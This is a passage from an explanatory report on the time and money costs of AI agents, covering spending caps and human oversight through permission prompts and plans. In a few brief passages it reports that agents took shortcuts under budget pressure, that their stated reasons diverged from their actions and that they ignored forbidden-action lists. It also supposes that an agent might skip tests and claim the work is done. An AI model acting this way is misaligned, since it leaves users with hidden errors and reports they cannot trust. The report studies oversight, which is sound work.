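Even a perfect forecast of running time leaves out how long the user will be busy. A 40-minute run takes almost none of the user's time if they do something else meanwhile, but a three-minute run that returns a subtly wrong answer may take half an hour to check. The time a user can expect to spend on a delegated task is:

*i* + *w* + *c* + *qr*

Here *i* is the time spent writing instructions, *w* is waiting time the user can't use for anything else, *c* is the time spent checking, *q* is the chance of having to redo the work, and *r* is how long redoing it takes.

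If a task takes 30 minutes by hand, a user who delegates it might spend five minutes on instructions and eight minutes on checking, with no idle waiting. With a one-in-four chance of having to redo everything by hand, the user can expect to spend 20.5 minutes in total and save 9.5. If checking takes 20 minutes, the expected total rises to 32.5 minutes, longer than doing the task by hand. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, even eight minutes of checking costs $8, nearly four times as much as the example run.

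People can badly misjudge how AI affects the time a task takes. In 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, allowing AI on a random selection of them. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

That trial used tools from early 2025, and later estimates differ. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer). For new participants the estimate is 4% (from 15% shorter to 9% longer), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

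METR thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks for the same reason. Others found it hard to report how long a task took, because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. A stopwatch on the task would include that time, although the user lost little of it.

A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by counting only active human time. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6. The pilot compares two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. But it suggests that records of how long a user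 takes with one model can soon be out of date.

Figures for checking and redoing work are harder to find. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision, so some of the time saved writing code was spent on review. Developers often review one another's code, so this extra work may fall on a colleague and be missing from the delegating user's estimate.

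### A range from twenty past runs

Software can turn a short history into a usable forecast with simple arithmetic. Suppose it has recorded 20 runs on similar small bug fixes, including the failed ones, all with the same model and at current prices. These are illustrative costs in dollars, from lowest to highest:

0.85, 1.05, 1.20, 1.35, 1.50, 1.60, 1.75, 1.85, 2.00, 2.10, 2.30, 2.45, 2.60, 2.90, 3.20, 3.60, 4.10, 4.80, 5.60, 11.50

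The median is $2.20, halfway between the tenth and eleventh costs. The average is higher, at $2.92, because of the $11.50 run. The median is a better estimate of what one run will probably cost, while the average is better for budgeting a hundred such runs.

For forecasting the cost that one run in ten will exceed, $5.60 is a better figure than $4.80, even though two of the 20 runs cost more than $4.80. If the next run resembles the earlier ones, its cost is equally likely to fall into any of 21 gaps: below the lowest cost, between two neighboring costs, or above the highest. Three of these gaps lie above $4.80, so the chance of exceeding it is 3/21, or 14%. Only two lie above $5.60, so the chance of exceeding that figure is 9.5%.

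The software could then show a range such as "$2.20–$5.60", with a note that half of similar runs cost less than $2.20 and about one in ten costs more than $5.60. Without the note, a user might mistake $2.20 for the minimum or $5.60 for the maximum. The software can also alert the user or stop the run when its cost reaches the top of the range.

The same list can update the forecast during a run. Once a run has cost $3 and is still going, the 14 runs that finished for less no longer apply. The median of the other six is $4.45, so the estimate should rise from $2.20 to $4.45. Six runs give only a rough new range, but continuing to show $2.20 would be wrong.

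To check the range, the software counts how many of the next 20 runs cost more than $5.60. The expected number is about two, but chance alone can produce more. These probabilities allow for the fact that the range itself came from only 20 runs:

| Later runs above $5.60, out of 20 | Chance of at least this many if nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 5% |

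The range can therefore stand after three or four expensive runs, but six are a good reason to look for a cause, such as a new model, larger files or a habit of keeping old tasks in the same session. The software should also check that about half of the later runs cost less than $2.20, since the typical cost can change while the expensive runs stay the same. If either check fails, the software should rebuild the range using only runs made since the change. The same method works for running time and, if the user records it, time spent checking.

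## Showing the figures and setting limits

The top of a forecast range can be used to trigger either an alert, which lets the run continue, or a hard cap, which stops it. In the few experiments on AI carbon displays, people noticed the figures but seldom changed their behavior much. A user who can't afford a large bill therefore needs a cap as well as a meter. Several current products have no cap unless the user sets one.

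### What current products show

Coding agents tend to show cost figures only when the user asks for them. Anthropic says Claude Code users who pay by the token can type a command to see the cost of the current session. On paid plans, according to the third-party site ccclub, the usage screen also shows how much recent usage came from subagents, plugins and other add-ons, which helps users find the part of their setup that uses the most. This breakdown covers usage on only one computer.

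ChatGPT has a usage page in its settings. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* adds that some people on the Free and Go plans may see a button to add credits once they reach their limit. Someone who never opens the settings might not learn how much they have used until they see this offer to buy more.

A running total and a per-step figure reveal different problems. Each call in the example run costs about 5 cents, which looks negligible, but the total reaches $2.17. If the cache expires while the agent waits for an answer, the next call costs about $1.56, a jump that is obvious in a per-step display but partly hidden in a running total. A sensible default is to show the total and mark any step that costs many times the usual amount.

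Credits are harder to interpret than dollars because their price can vary. Warp, which makes a coding tool with built-in agents, sells 400 credits for $10 and 6,500 for $100, so a task that uses 100 credits costs $2.50 with the smallest pack and about $1.50 with the largest. According to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, administrators see amounts in credits or dollars, depending on how the customer pays.

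Carbon tools also have the problem that nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of ten. PRISM, a code editor plugin from the technology company ustwo and the University of Bristol, avoids absolute numbers in its main display. It rates each request against others in the same project, according to ShiftMag's *This IDE Plugin Shows the Energy Cost of Your AI Prompts*. Requests below the median are green, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are amber, and the top tenth are red.

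This rating needs only a rough ranking, not accurate energy data. But about half of all requests will be green however much energy they use, and a developer who halved the size of every request would see the same mix of colors. PRISM also combines input and output tokens in one estimate. An agent's calls consist almost entirely of input, so the color would probably reflect the length of the conversation more than the user's latest request, and calls late in a long run would tend to be red.

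Everyday equivalents are easier to grasp than grams or watt-hours. *GPTFOOTPRINT* (Graves, Peng and colleagues, 2025) converted energy into hours of powering a light bulb and water into cups, and study participants found these units clear. An equivalent still needs a range. At 28 to 460 Wh, the example run would power a 10-watt bulb for about 3 to 46 hours.

### What carbon displays do to behavior

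GPTFootprint, a browser extension, overlays ChatGPT's page with a panel that users can move but not close. Besides the light bulb and the cups of water, the panel shows an "Eco Score" from 0 to 100, which falls with every query, and faster when queries come in quick succession. Every seven queries, a popup suggests taking a break, and the user has to click "Continue Using Anyway" to dismiss it.

Nine students used the extension for seven days. On average, they rated how much they had learned at 4.1 out of 5, and several reported guilt or shock. But their total queries rose from 113 in the week before to 134 (18.6%). Four students used ChatGPT less, four used it more and one used it the same amount. Several said that they needed ChatGPT too much to cut back, or that one person's use made no difference.

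The popup may have had a small effect. It appeared ten times, and the student waited at least 24 minutes before the next query on three occasions and sent it within ten minutes on the other seven. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the three long pauses would have happened anyway.

One student had necessary writing to do that week and went from 1 query to 16, which accounts for 15 of the 21 extra queries. The rise in total use is therefore not evidence that the display backfired. With nine people and one week, a single deadline can outweigh any effect of the extension. The study does show that vivid figures don't reliably reduce use, even when they are probably too high. GPTFootprint assumed 2.9 Wh per query, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate for a typical ChatGPT query.

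A display might work better if it appeared when users were making a choice and offered a greener option. *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces* (Starke, Dauth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 93 people, mostly students and young adults. Participants imagined asking a chatbot for a recipe, a summary of a PDF or an image. For each task, they chose three times among options that differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. One group also saw a plant under each option: green and alive for low impact, yellow and drooping for moderate, and red and dead for high.

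| Choices | Without plants | With plants |
|---|---|---|
| Low environmental impact | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| High environmental impact | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Low output quality | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| Slow processing | 34.1% | 31.8% |

The plants raised the share of low-impact choices by six percentage points. People who saw them accepted lower quality more often, but they did not accept slower processing more often. Starke and colleagues list as a limitation of the study that a user who dislikes a low-quality answer may ask again and use more energy than one good answer would have taken.

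Even the six-point effect is less certain than it looks. The reported significance levels match a calculation that treats all 837 choices as independent, but each person made nine choices, and one person's choices tend to be similar. The two groups also saw different layouts, with three chatbot screens side by side for the plant group and one for the other group. And because the options were mock-ups, nobody had to wait longer after choosing a slow one.

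In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a working chatbot with a default mode and five "eco modes", each slower than the last and with lower estimated emissions. In the mildest eco mode, text appeared at about half the normal speed. In the slowest, the first word took almost three times as long to arrive as in the default mode, and the rest of the text took about ten times as long. The 89 participants, computer science students in a required ethics course, tried the modes and said whether they preferred each one to the default.

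About 45% preferred the mildest eco mode and under 5% the slowest. Students who noticed a mode's carbon saving had about five times the odds of preferring it, after allowing for the delays and other differences they noticed. Those with stronger environmental views were more willing to use the mildest mode, but this difference faded as the delays grew. Asked about regular use, 22% said they were at least somewhat likely to use such a system and 65% said they were unlikely to.

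The participants were students in an ethics class, who may have given the answers they thought the teacher wanted, and this probably made the eco modes look better than they would in ordinary use. The chatbot also had no stop button, so anyone who chose a slow mode had to sit through the whole response, which probably made the eco modes look worse.

The savings shown on screen were also simulated, and they were very large. Kim and colleagues put the mildest mode's saving at about 12 g of carbon dioxide per query. Epoch AI's energy estimate implies that a typical ChatGPT query on an average US grid emits only about a tenth of a gram in total. The gap probably comes largely from the study's baseline, in which four GPUs handled one request at a time, whereas commercial providers process many together. Students who saw realistic savings might have been less willing to wait. Kim and colleagues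 warn that overstating exact savings risks greenwashing.

All three studies concern chat, where a person waits for each answer. An agent that works in the background for 20 minutes could take 40 without bothering a user who is away. A slower, cleaner mode may therefore suit agents better than chatbots, but no experiment has tested that. The studies also don't show what effect displaying costs in dollars would have, or whether any effect would last beyond a week.

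PRISM's makers have only informal evidence so far. They tried the plugin with students and ustwo's own engineers, and several users said that seeing the estimates made them more deliberate. Some wrote shorter, more precise prompts or paid closer attention to which model they used.

### Older evidence from homes and phones

Household electricity displays have been studied for longer. Jessoe and Rapson's *Knowledge Is (Less) Power* (2014) reports a 2011 randomized trial in more than 400 Connecticut homes. The utility announced temporary price increases. Homes that received only the announcement cut their electricity use by 0–7% during those periods, while homes that also had a live display of their consumption cut it by 8–22%.

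Those families could save money by switching off something they hardly needed for a few hours. A carbon display on a chatbot offers users no such saving and no easy substitute. Graves and colleagues similarly argue that this kind of feedback works best on habits that bring the user little benefit, whereas their students found ChatGPT valuable. They also note that the effects of environmental feedback can fade. If the chance to save money makes people respond, a cost meter should influence someone who pays by the token more than someone on a flat monthly fee.

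Mobile phones offer a precedent for alerts. By 2013, US carriers had agreed to notify customers who exceeded their allowances. Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, studied phone bills from the early 2000s and found that customers paid little attention to how much they had used, so an alert would give them new information. But their model predicted that the agreement would leave the average customer $33 a year worse off, because carriers would raise monthly fees to make up for lost overage charges.

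That figure is a prediction from an economic model, based on calling plans that no longer exist. It is still a reason to be cautious about judging alerts only by whether users respond to them, because an AI company that earns less from accidental overspending could raise its subscription price too.

### The wallet that refilled itself

An alert also helps only if the user sees it in time and acts on it. If a runaway job costs $50 an hour and the warning email arrives at midnight, a user who wakes at seven has lost another $350.

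Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that in August 2026 Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, was paying for weekend coding sessions from a prepaid token wallet, which charged his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty. At dinner, he checked a usage dashboard on his phone and found that the weekend's session had cost $1,000.

That would pay for about 460 of the example runs on Fable 5.2. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in large companies at around $13 per developer per active day, so Jenkins had spent as much as an average developer would in 77 active days. Many of his employees had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had exempted himself. He blamed part of the bill on the agent's mistakes and part on letting conversations drift toward things he didn't want.

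The dashboard was accurate, but Jenkins read it only after he had spent the money. A prepaid balance normally works as a hard cap, because the agent stops when the money runs out. Automatic refills remove the cap while the account still looks prepaid. Default settings therefore matter a great deal, and they differ between products.

| Account | Automatic refills | Monthly limit on refills |
|---|---|---|
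| OpenAI API, prepaid | On, unless the customer turns them off during setup | Optional |
| ChatGPT workspace | Off, until the customer turns them on | None, unless the customer enters one |
| Warp | Off for new subscribers | $200 at first, adjustable |

Warp's default settings limit spending even if the user never changes them. The other two rely on customers to set a limit. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT workspace allows unlimited automatic purchases if the limit is left blank.

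Even a limit on refills doesn't fully limit spending. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* explains that manual purchases don't count toward the limit and that customers can still use any credits already in the account. Access may also continue for a while after the balance reaches zero. OpenAI deducts the overrun from the next purchase and warns customers not to rely on the balance as an instant cutoff.

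Whether Anthropic's products stop at a spending limit depends on how the user pays. Anthropic says subscribers who buy extra usage can continue until they reach a monthly spend limit, or until their balance runs out if automatic refills are off. For people who use Claude Code with an API key, which bills each token to a developer account, Anthropic's guide lists "no hard stop".

### Should hard caps be the default?

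The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that any service that charges by usage should cut customers off at a set monthly amount unless they choose otherwise. Agents make it easy to start things that cost money, such as data services and hosted applications, and inexperienced users may not realize that the charges can keep growing overnight. Willison therefore considers warning emails inadequate.

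The main objection is that a cap can break a live service. If an online shop reaches its budget on a busy Saturday, customers get error messages and the owner loses sales. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would rather have errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000. Those who disagree could tick a clearly worded box to remove the cap and accept responsibility for the charges.

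Whether a service should return errors or keep adding to the bill depends on what it earns. A shop that takes $500 an hour shouldn't close over an extra $50 of computing, but a hobby project that earns nothing should. Willison's default suits both, because a business that would lose a lot from an outage has a strong reason to find the box, while a beginner may not know the risk exists. The default will still hurt a business that grows quickly and forgets its cap, so users should get an alert well before they reach it.

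The objection also applies much less to an agent's own run than to what the agent has built. Stopping a coding agent leaves a job unfinished, but the shop's existing website stays up. Giving the agent and the website different budgets makes it possible to stop one without the other. Google Cloud's spend caps, which Willison says launched in July 2026, apply to specific services within a project, so a customer could in principle cap model use and leave the web server alone. The spending limits that Amazon's cloud division announced in September, at first for only some customers, pause the whole project for the rest of the month.

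A gentler option is to switch to a cheaper model when the budget runs out. Langdock, which gives companies access to several AI models, offers such a fallback, although requests through a member's personal API key return an error instead. A fallback is often better than nothing in a chat, but it is riskier in the middle of an agent's run, because the weaker model may mishandle work that the stronger one began and cannot reuse its cache.

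### What to limit, and over what period

Different limits catch different failures.

| Limit on | Stops | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Any run with high model charges | What the agent buys, unless the software counts it |
| Calls | An agent that repeats the same steps | A few calls with very large files |
| Time | A run that hangs | Many subagents working at once |
| Purchases | Overspending in shops | Charges for tokens and tools |

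A limit on calls is easy to enforce, but it controls cost only loosely. Forty calls cost $2.17 in the example run and $8.78 at the engineer's averages. A time limit controls cost even more loosely, because a hundred subagents can use a hundred times as many tokens as one agent in the same ten minutes. Limits on calls and time are most useful as a backup, such as when a subscriber on a flat fee has no dollar figure to cap. A limit in grams of carbon would be close to arbitrary as long as estimates for the same run differ 16-fold.

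A spending limit can apply to a single run or to a month, and each catches overspending that the other misses. The 20 past bug fixes cost $2.92 on average and $11.50 at most. The top of their forecast range, $5.60, would work well as an alert but poorly as a hard cap, because it would stop about one normal run in ten. A $12 cap would stop fewer than one in 20.

With that cap alone, a user who starts 100 runs a month would expect to spend $292 but could spend up to $1,200. Adding a monthly cap of $400 lowers that maximum to $400. But with the monthly cap alone, one runaway job could use the whole $400 on the first day and leave nothing for the other 99 runs.

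The same problem arises between people who share a budget. When a company turns on extra usage in Langdock, the whole workspace has a default limit of €1,000 a month, but individual users have none. One person's agent could use up everyone's allowance, so Langdock recommends adding individual limits. ChatGPT's enterprise plans let administrators set a monthly limit for each user and a separate cap for the workspace.

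Caps are also inexact, because the provider reports a call's token use only when the call is complete. Software that adds up the charges can therefore stop the next call but not the current one. If a hundred subagents are each in the middle of a call when the run reaches its cap, the run would exceed it by about $5 at the example run's cost per call, or $22 at the engineer's average. To stay strictly under the limit, the software has to reserve enough money for every call in progress, and should allow for each one being expensive.

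### Stopping without leaving a mess

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cost more than it saves. Suppose the agent on the museum errand reaches its limit after paying for one set of tickets but before paying for the other. If the software discards the run, the user may start again, and the new run may buy the first set a second time.

The software should therefore stop only between actions. Before each action, it can check that the remaining budget covers the action and any work needed to finish or undo it. Steps that only make sense together should count as one action. For example, an agent moving files to a new folder shouldn't stop between deleting the old copies and checking the new ones.

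Payments need extra care because the connection can fail after the agent sends a payment request, leaving it unclear whether the shop charged the card. Many payment systems solve this with an idempotency key, a unique code that the software attaches to the request. If the software sends the request again with the same code, the payment system detects the repeat and doesn't charge the card twice.

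The software also has to save enough for someone to continue the work, including the conversation, the changed files, a list of completed actions and anything still in progress. A coding agent can keep unfinished changes on a separate branch so the working version of the program stays intact. The list should highlight anything that continues to cost money, such as a rented server, because stopping the agent doesn't switch it off.

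Resuming a stopped run also costs money. The cache has probably expired by the time the user raises the limit, and rebuilding the example run's context costs about $1.50. Resuming from a short handover note is cheaper, but the note may omit something the next run needs. The agent should write the note while the cache is still fresh, when the extra call costs about 5 cents. This is a good reason to have two thresholds. At the lower one, the software prompts the agent to wrap up. At the higher one, it stops the run unless the agent is in the middle of an action that can't be safely interrupted.

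### Agents that know their remaining budget

The two thresholds work better if the agent can plan around them, and software can help by adding the remaining budget to the prompt before each call. Research on web-search agents suggests that this is useful. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger allowance of tool calls didn't improve agents' performance by itself, but agents used the allowance better when they also received a running count of calls used and remaining.

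A limit can also make an agent's work worse. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, described this in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). The model tracked how much of its context window remained, and it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that little was left. It often underestimated the remaining space, so it sometimes rushed when it had plenty. To fix this, Cognition gave the model a much larger window but used only part of it.

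That example concerns context rather than money, and the model is more than a year old, but a dollar budget could plausibly have the same effect. An agent short of money might skip the tests and report that the work is done, which would turn a visible overrun into a hidden error. An agent might also do the opposite and treat the budget as an amount to use up, like the GPT-6 Astra runs in AgentTime that appeared to finish early and then sleep.

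A budget in the prompt can guide the agent, but software that the agent can't change has to enforce the cap. Compaction may remove the instruction, and Lin and colleagues found that agents are slow to recognize a failing run. Software that displays a budget-limited result should state that the agent was near its limit, so that the user knows to look for skipped steps.

### Limits on what an agent can buy

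Purchases need their own limit because they can cost many times more than the tokens an agent uses. For example, on November 13, OpenAI announced a payment system for its consumer agents, called Dots (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The system requires a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026) describes the steps in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

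For now, the agent can't buy anything through Wallet unless the user is there to approve it. But approvals don't limit total spending, since a user can approve ten purchases of $50 and spend $500 without crossing any threshold. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely and to set standing limits on spending, categories or time periods.

Wallet is also available to only some of the people who have the agents. It started with adult Pro subscribers in the United States, while dots became available to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. One example in that announcement is an agent that notices a lower price on a television the user recently bought and starts a refund request once the user approves.

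Shops and airlines also limit what agents can buy. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site and that United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets. Fraud-detection systems may decline a legitimate purchase or cancel it later. An agent that books a trip through several sellers can therefore end up with a hotel and no flight, even though its user approved both.

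Buyers keep their card's usual protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. But a user who wanted a museum ticket for Saturday and approved one for Tuesday may have little basis for a dispute, because the ticket isn't defective and there would be a record that the user approved it.

When standing limits arrive, they will need to cap spending per week or month as well as per purchase, because a per-purchase limit doesn't stop many small purchases from adding up. The software should also count what the user has committed to pay, not only today's charge. A $10 monthly subscription fits under a $20 limit but costs $120 over a year.

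## Approving plans and actions while an agent works

A spending limit won't stop an agent from buying a museum ticket for the wrong day. The user has to catch that mistake in the agent's plan, at a permission prompt or while watching the agent work. In a test with more than a thousand people, participants refused only about one in seven dangerous commands. Editing a plan lets users state what they want, but it doesn't reliably help them recognize a bad plan. People who watch an agent tend to see only what it is doing. This evidence favors a few well-explained approval requests, at points where a mistake would be hard to undo, over many routine ones.

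### The controls in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research interface in which the agent first writes a plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, add new ones or ask for a different plan, and the agent doesn't carry out any steps until the user accepts the plan. A plan written as a computer program could express more, but fewer people could read it.

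Once the run starts, the user sees the agent's browser next to a written account of its actions. They can pause the agent and type a correction, or click in the browser to take over, for example to prove to a website that they are human or to choose a seat themselves. The agent can interrupt the user with a question, but it is instructed to try other ways of solving the problem first.

Whether an action triggers a permission prompt depends on whether it can be reversed. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, trigger a prompt, and those that never are, such as scrolling, do not. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model judges each click. On the museum errand, the click that opens a calendar should go through, while the click that pays should trigger a prompt.

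According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browser agent Operator also required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and it declined some high-risk tasks.

Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to supervise three tasks at once, one of which was ordering a pizza. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to the cart, while four wanted to approve payments. Four wanted to be able to change the plan on the spot instead of only approving or refusing. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that users be able to choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach, since the agent may otherwise try another way.

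Even a little help might improve an agent's results considerably. Mozannar and colleagues replaced the user with a language model that had a human-written plan for each of 162 test questions. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked for help on only 10% of the questions. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer on the 18% of questions where the agent had none, so much of the gain could come from those answers. A simulated user also reads everything it receives, whereas a real user might get bored and skip some of it.

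### How developers supervise agents

Real users are more selective. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents and found four kinds of oversight work.

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | The agent didn't always follow them |
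| Planning with the agent | Corrected its plan and split the job into small tasks | Knowing how much detail it needed |
| Watching live | Glanced at its logs and stopped it when necessary | Its stated reasons didn't always match its actions |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | The code was unfamiliar, and each fix required another review |

Developers rarely watched the agent live. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the few who did only skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting the agent partway through didn't work well. One developer had given up on it and instead stopped the agent to limit the damage, rewrote the instructions and started again.

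Many developers also treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One said they looked only at the plan and the result, and didn't care what happened in between. This saves time, but it fails when the agent departs from the plan or when the plan leaves out an important detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise argues that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later action. In three of the four sets of tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps. A plan to "find the tickets, then buy them" can be correct even if the agent then buys tickets for the wrong day.

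Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers, and most gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025. Developers who now leave agents running for hours have more reason to watch them but are even less likely to watch the whole run.

### The test with one dangerous command

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic then made an automated reviewer the default for subscribers on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the change.

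A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

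| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. Testers refused 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed. Someone who answers prompts the way these testers did would add very little protection beyond what the reviewer provides.

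Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people get used to prompts and stop reading them. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider this fatigue a core vulnerability.

The decline is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because the two rates come from different testers, who each saw only one dangerous command. Unless the vendor timed the swap randomly, testers who rushed may have been more likely to get past 50 prompts before the swap. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands at the start, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough to fix that.

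### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when users let agents run for longer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could hurt them, and a developer with years of work on the same computer would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch. The catch rate in ordinary work may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the reviewer's.

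The 89% is also uncertain because it depends on which dangerous commands the study used. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the same test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% but be useless. Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but notes that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the reviewer protects against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

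Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

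In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The gap suggests that people read a plan and form an opinion about it, which they seldom do with a single command. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users also don't necessarily find faults in the plans they reject, because sending a plan back is a normal way to add a preference.

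A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either tried that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Software shouldn't treat these choices as a carefully considered policy. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

### What a prompt shows

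Some approval prompts give users little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves the user to guess what the action will do. Others, including Claude Code by default, show the raw command, which a programmer can often assess but most other people can't. Previews of the changes are more informative, but products mainly offer them for file edits, not for commands.

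Even a programmer can't always tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often prompts prevent damage.

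People can judge a request better when they understand it. In Yan's privacy experiment, about 65% of the people who were asked about every action refused each needless request. That is nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's test, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to wording alone.

### Do experienced users supervise more or less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%.

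More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that these users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

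In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If these shares are the same for new and experienced users, corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%, a real but small increase.

It may not reflect a change in anyone's habits. Everyone in this data had signed up after mid-September 2025, so a user with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who used it that much may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input regardless of how closely they watched.

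The number of interventions is a poor measure of supervision because users may intervene less when the agent improves and more when it makes more mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The data therefore shows less checking before actions and slightly more correction during the run. It can't show whether users caught a larger share of the agent's mistakes, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic's later test suggests that users lost little protection by giving up approvals, which caught so few dangerous commands. But the interviews with developers suggest that they replaced approvals with occasional glances rather than steady watching. Steady watching is realistic for the median turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but hardly for the longest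 0.1% of turns, which ran for more than 45 minutes. Experienced users probably use their attention more efficiently, but there is no good evidence that they supervise better.

### What editing a plan adds

Users push back on plans much more often than on commands, so having them approve the plan looks like a promising alternative. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated errands, such as setting an alarm and paying a credit card bill. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could review and change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

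Taking part did not help people judge plans. In all four groups, people's trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time. On the three errands where the agent's plan was flawed, 79% to 97% of the people who couldn't edit the plan still trusted it.

The effect on results varied from errand to errand. The table shows how often each group got the right outcome.

| Errand | Agent's plan | Neither | Edit plan | Review actions | Both |
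|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
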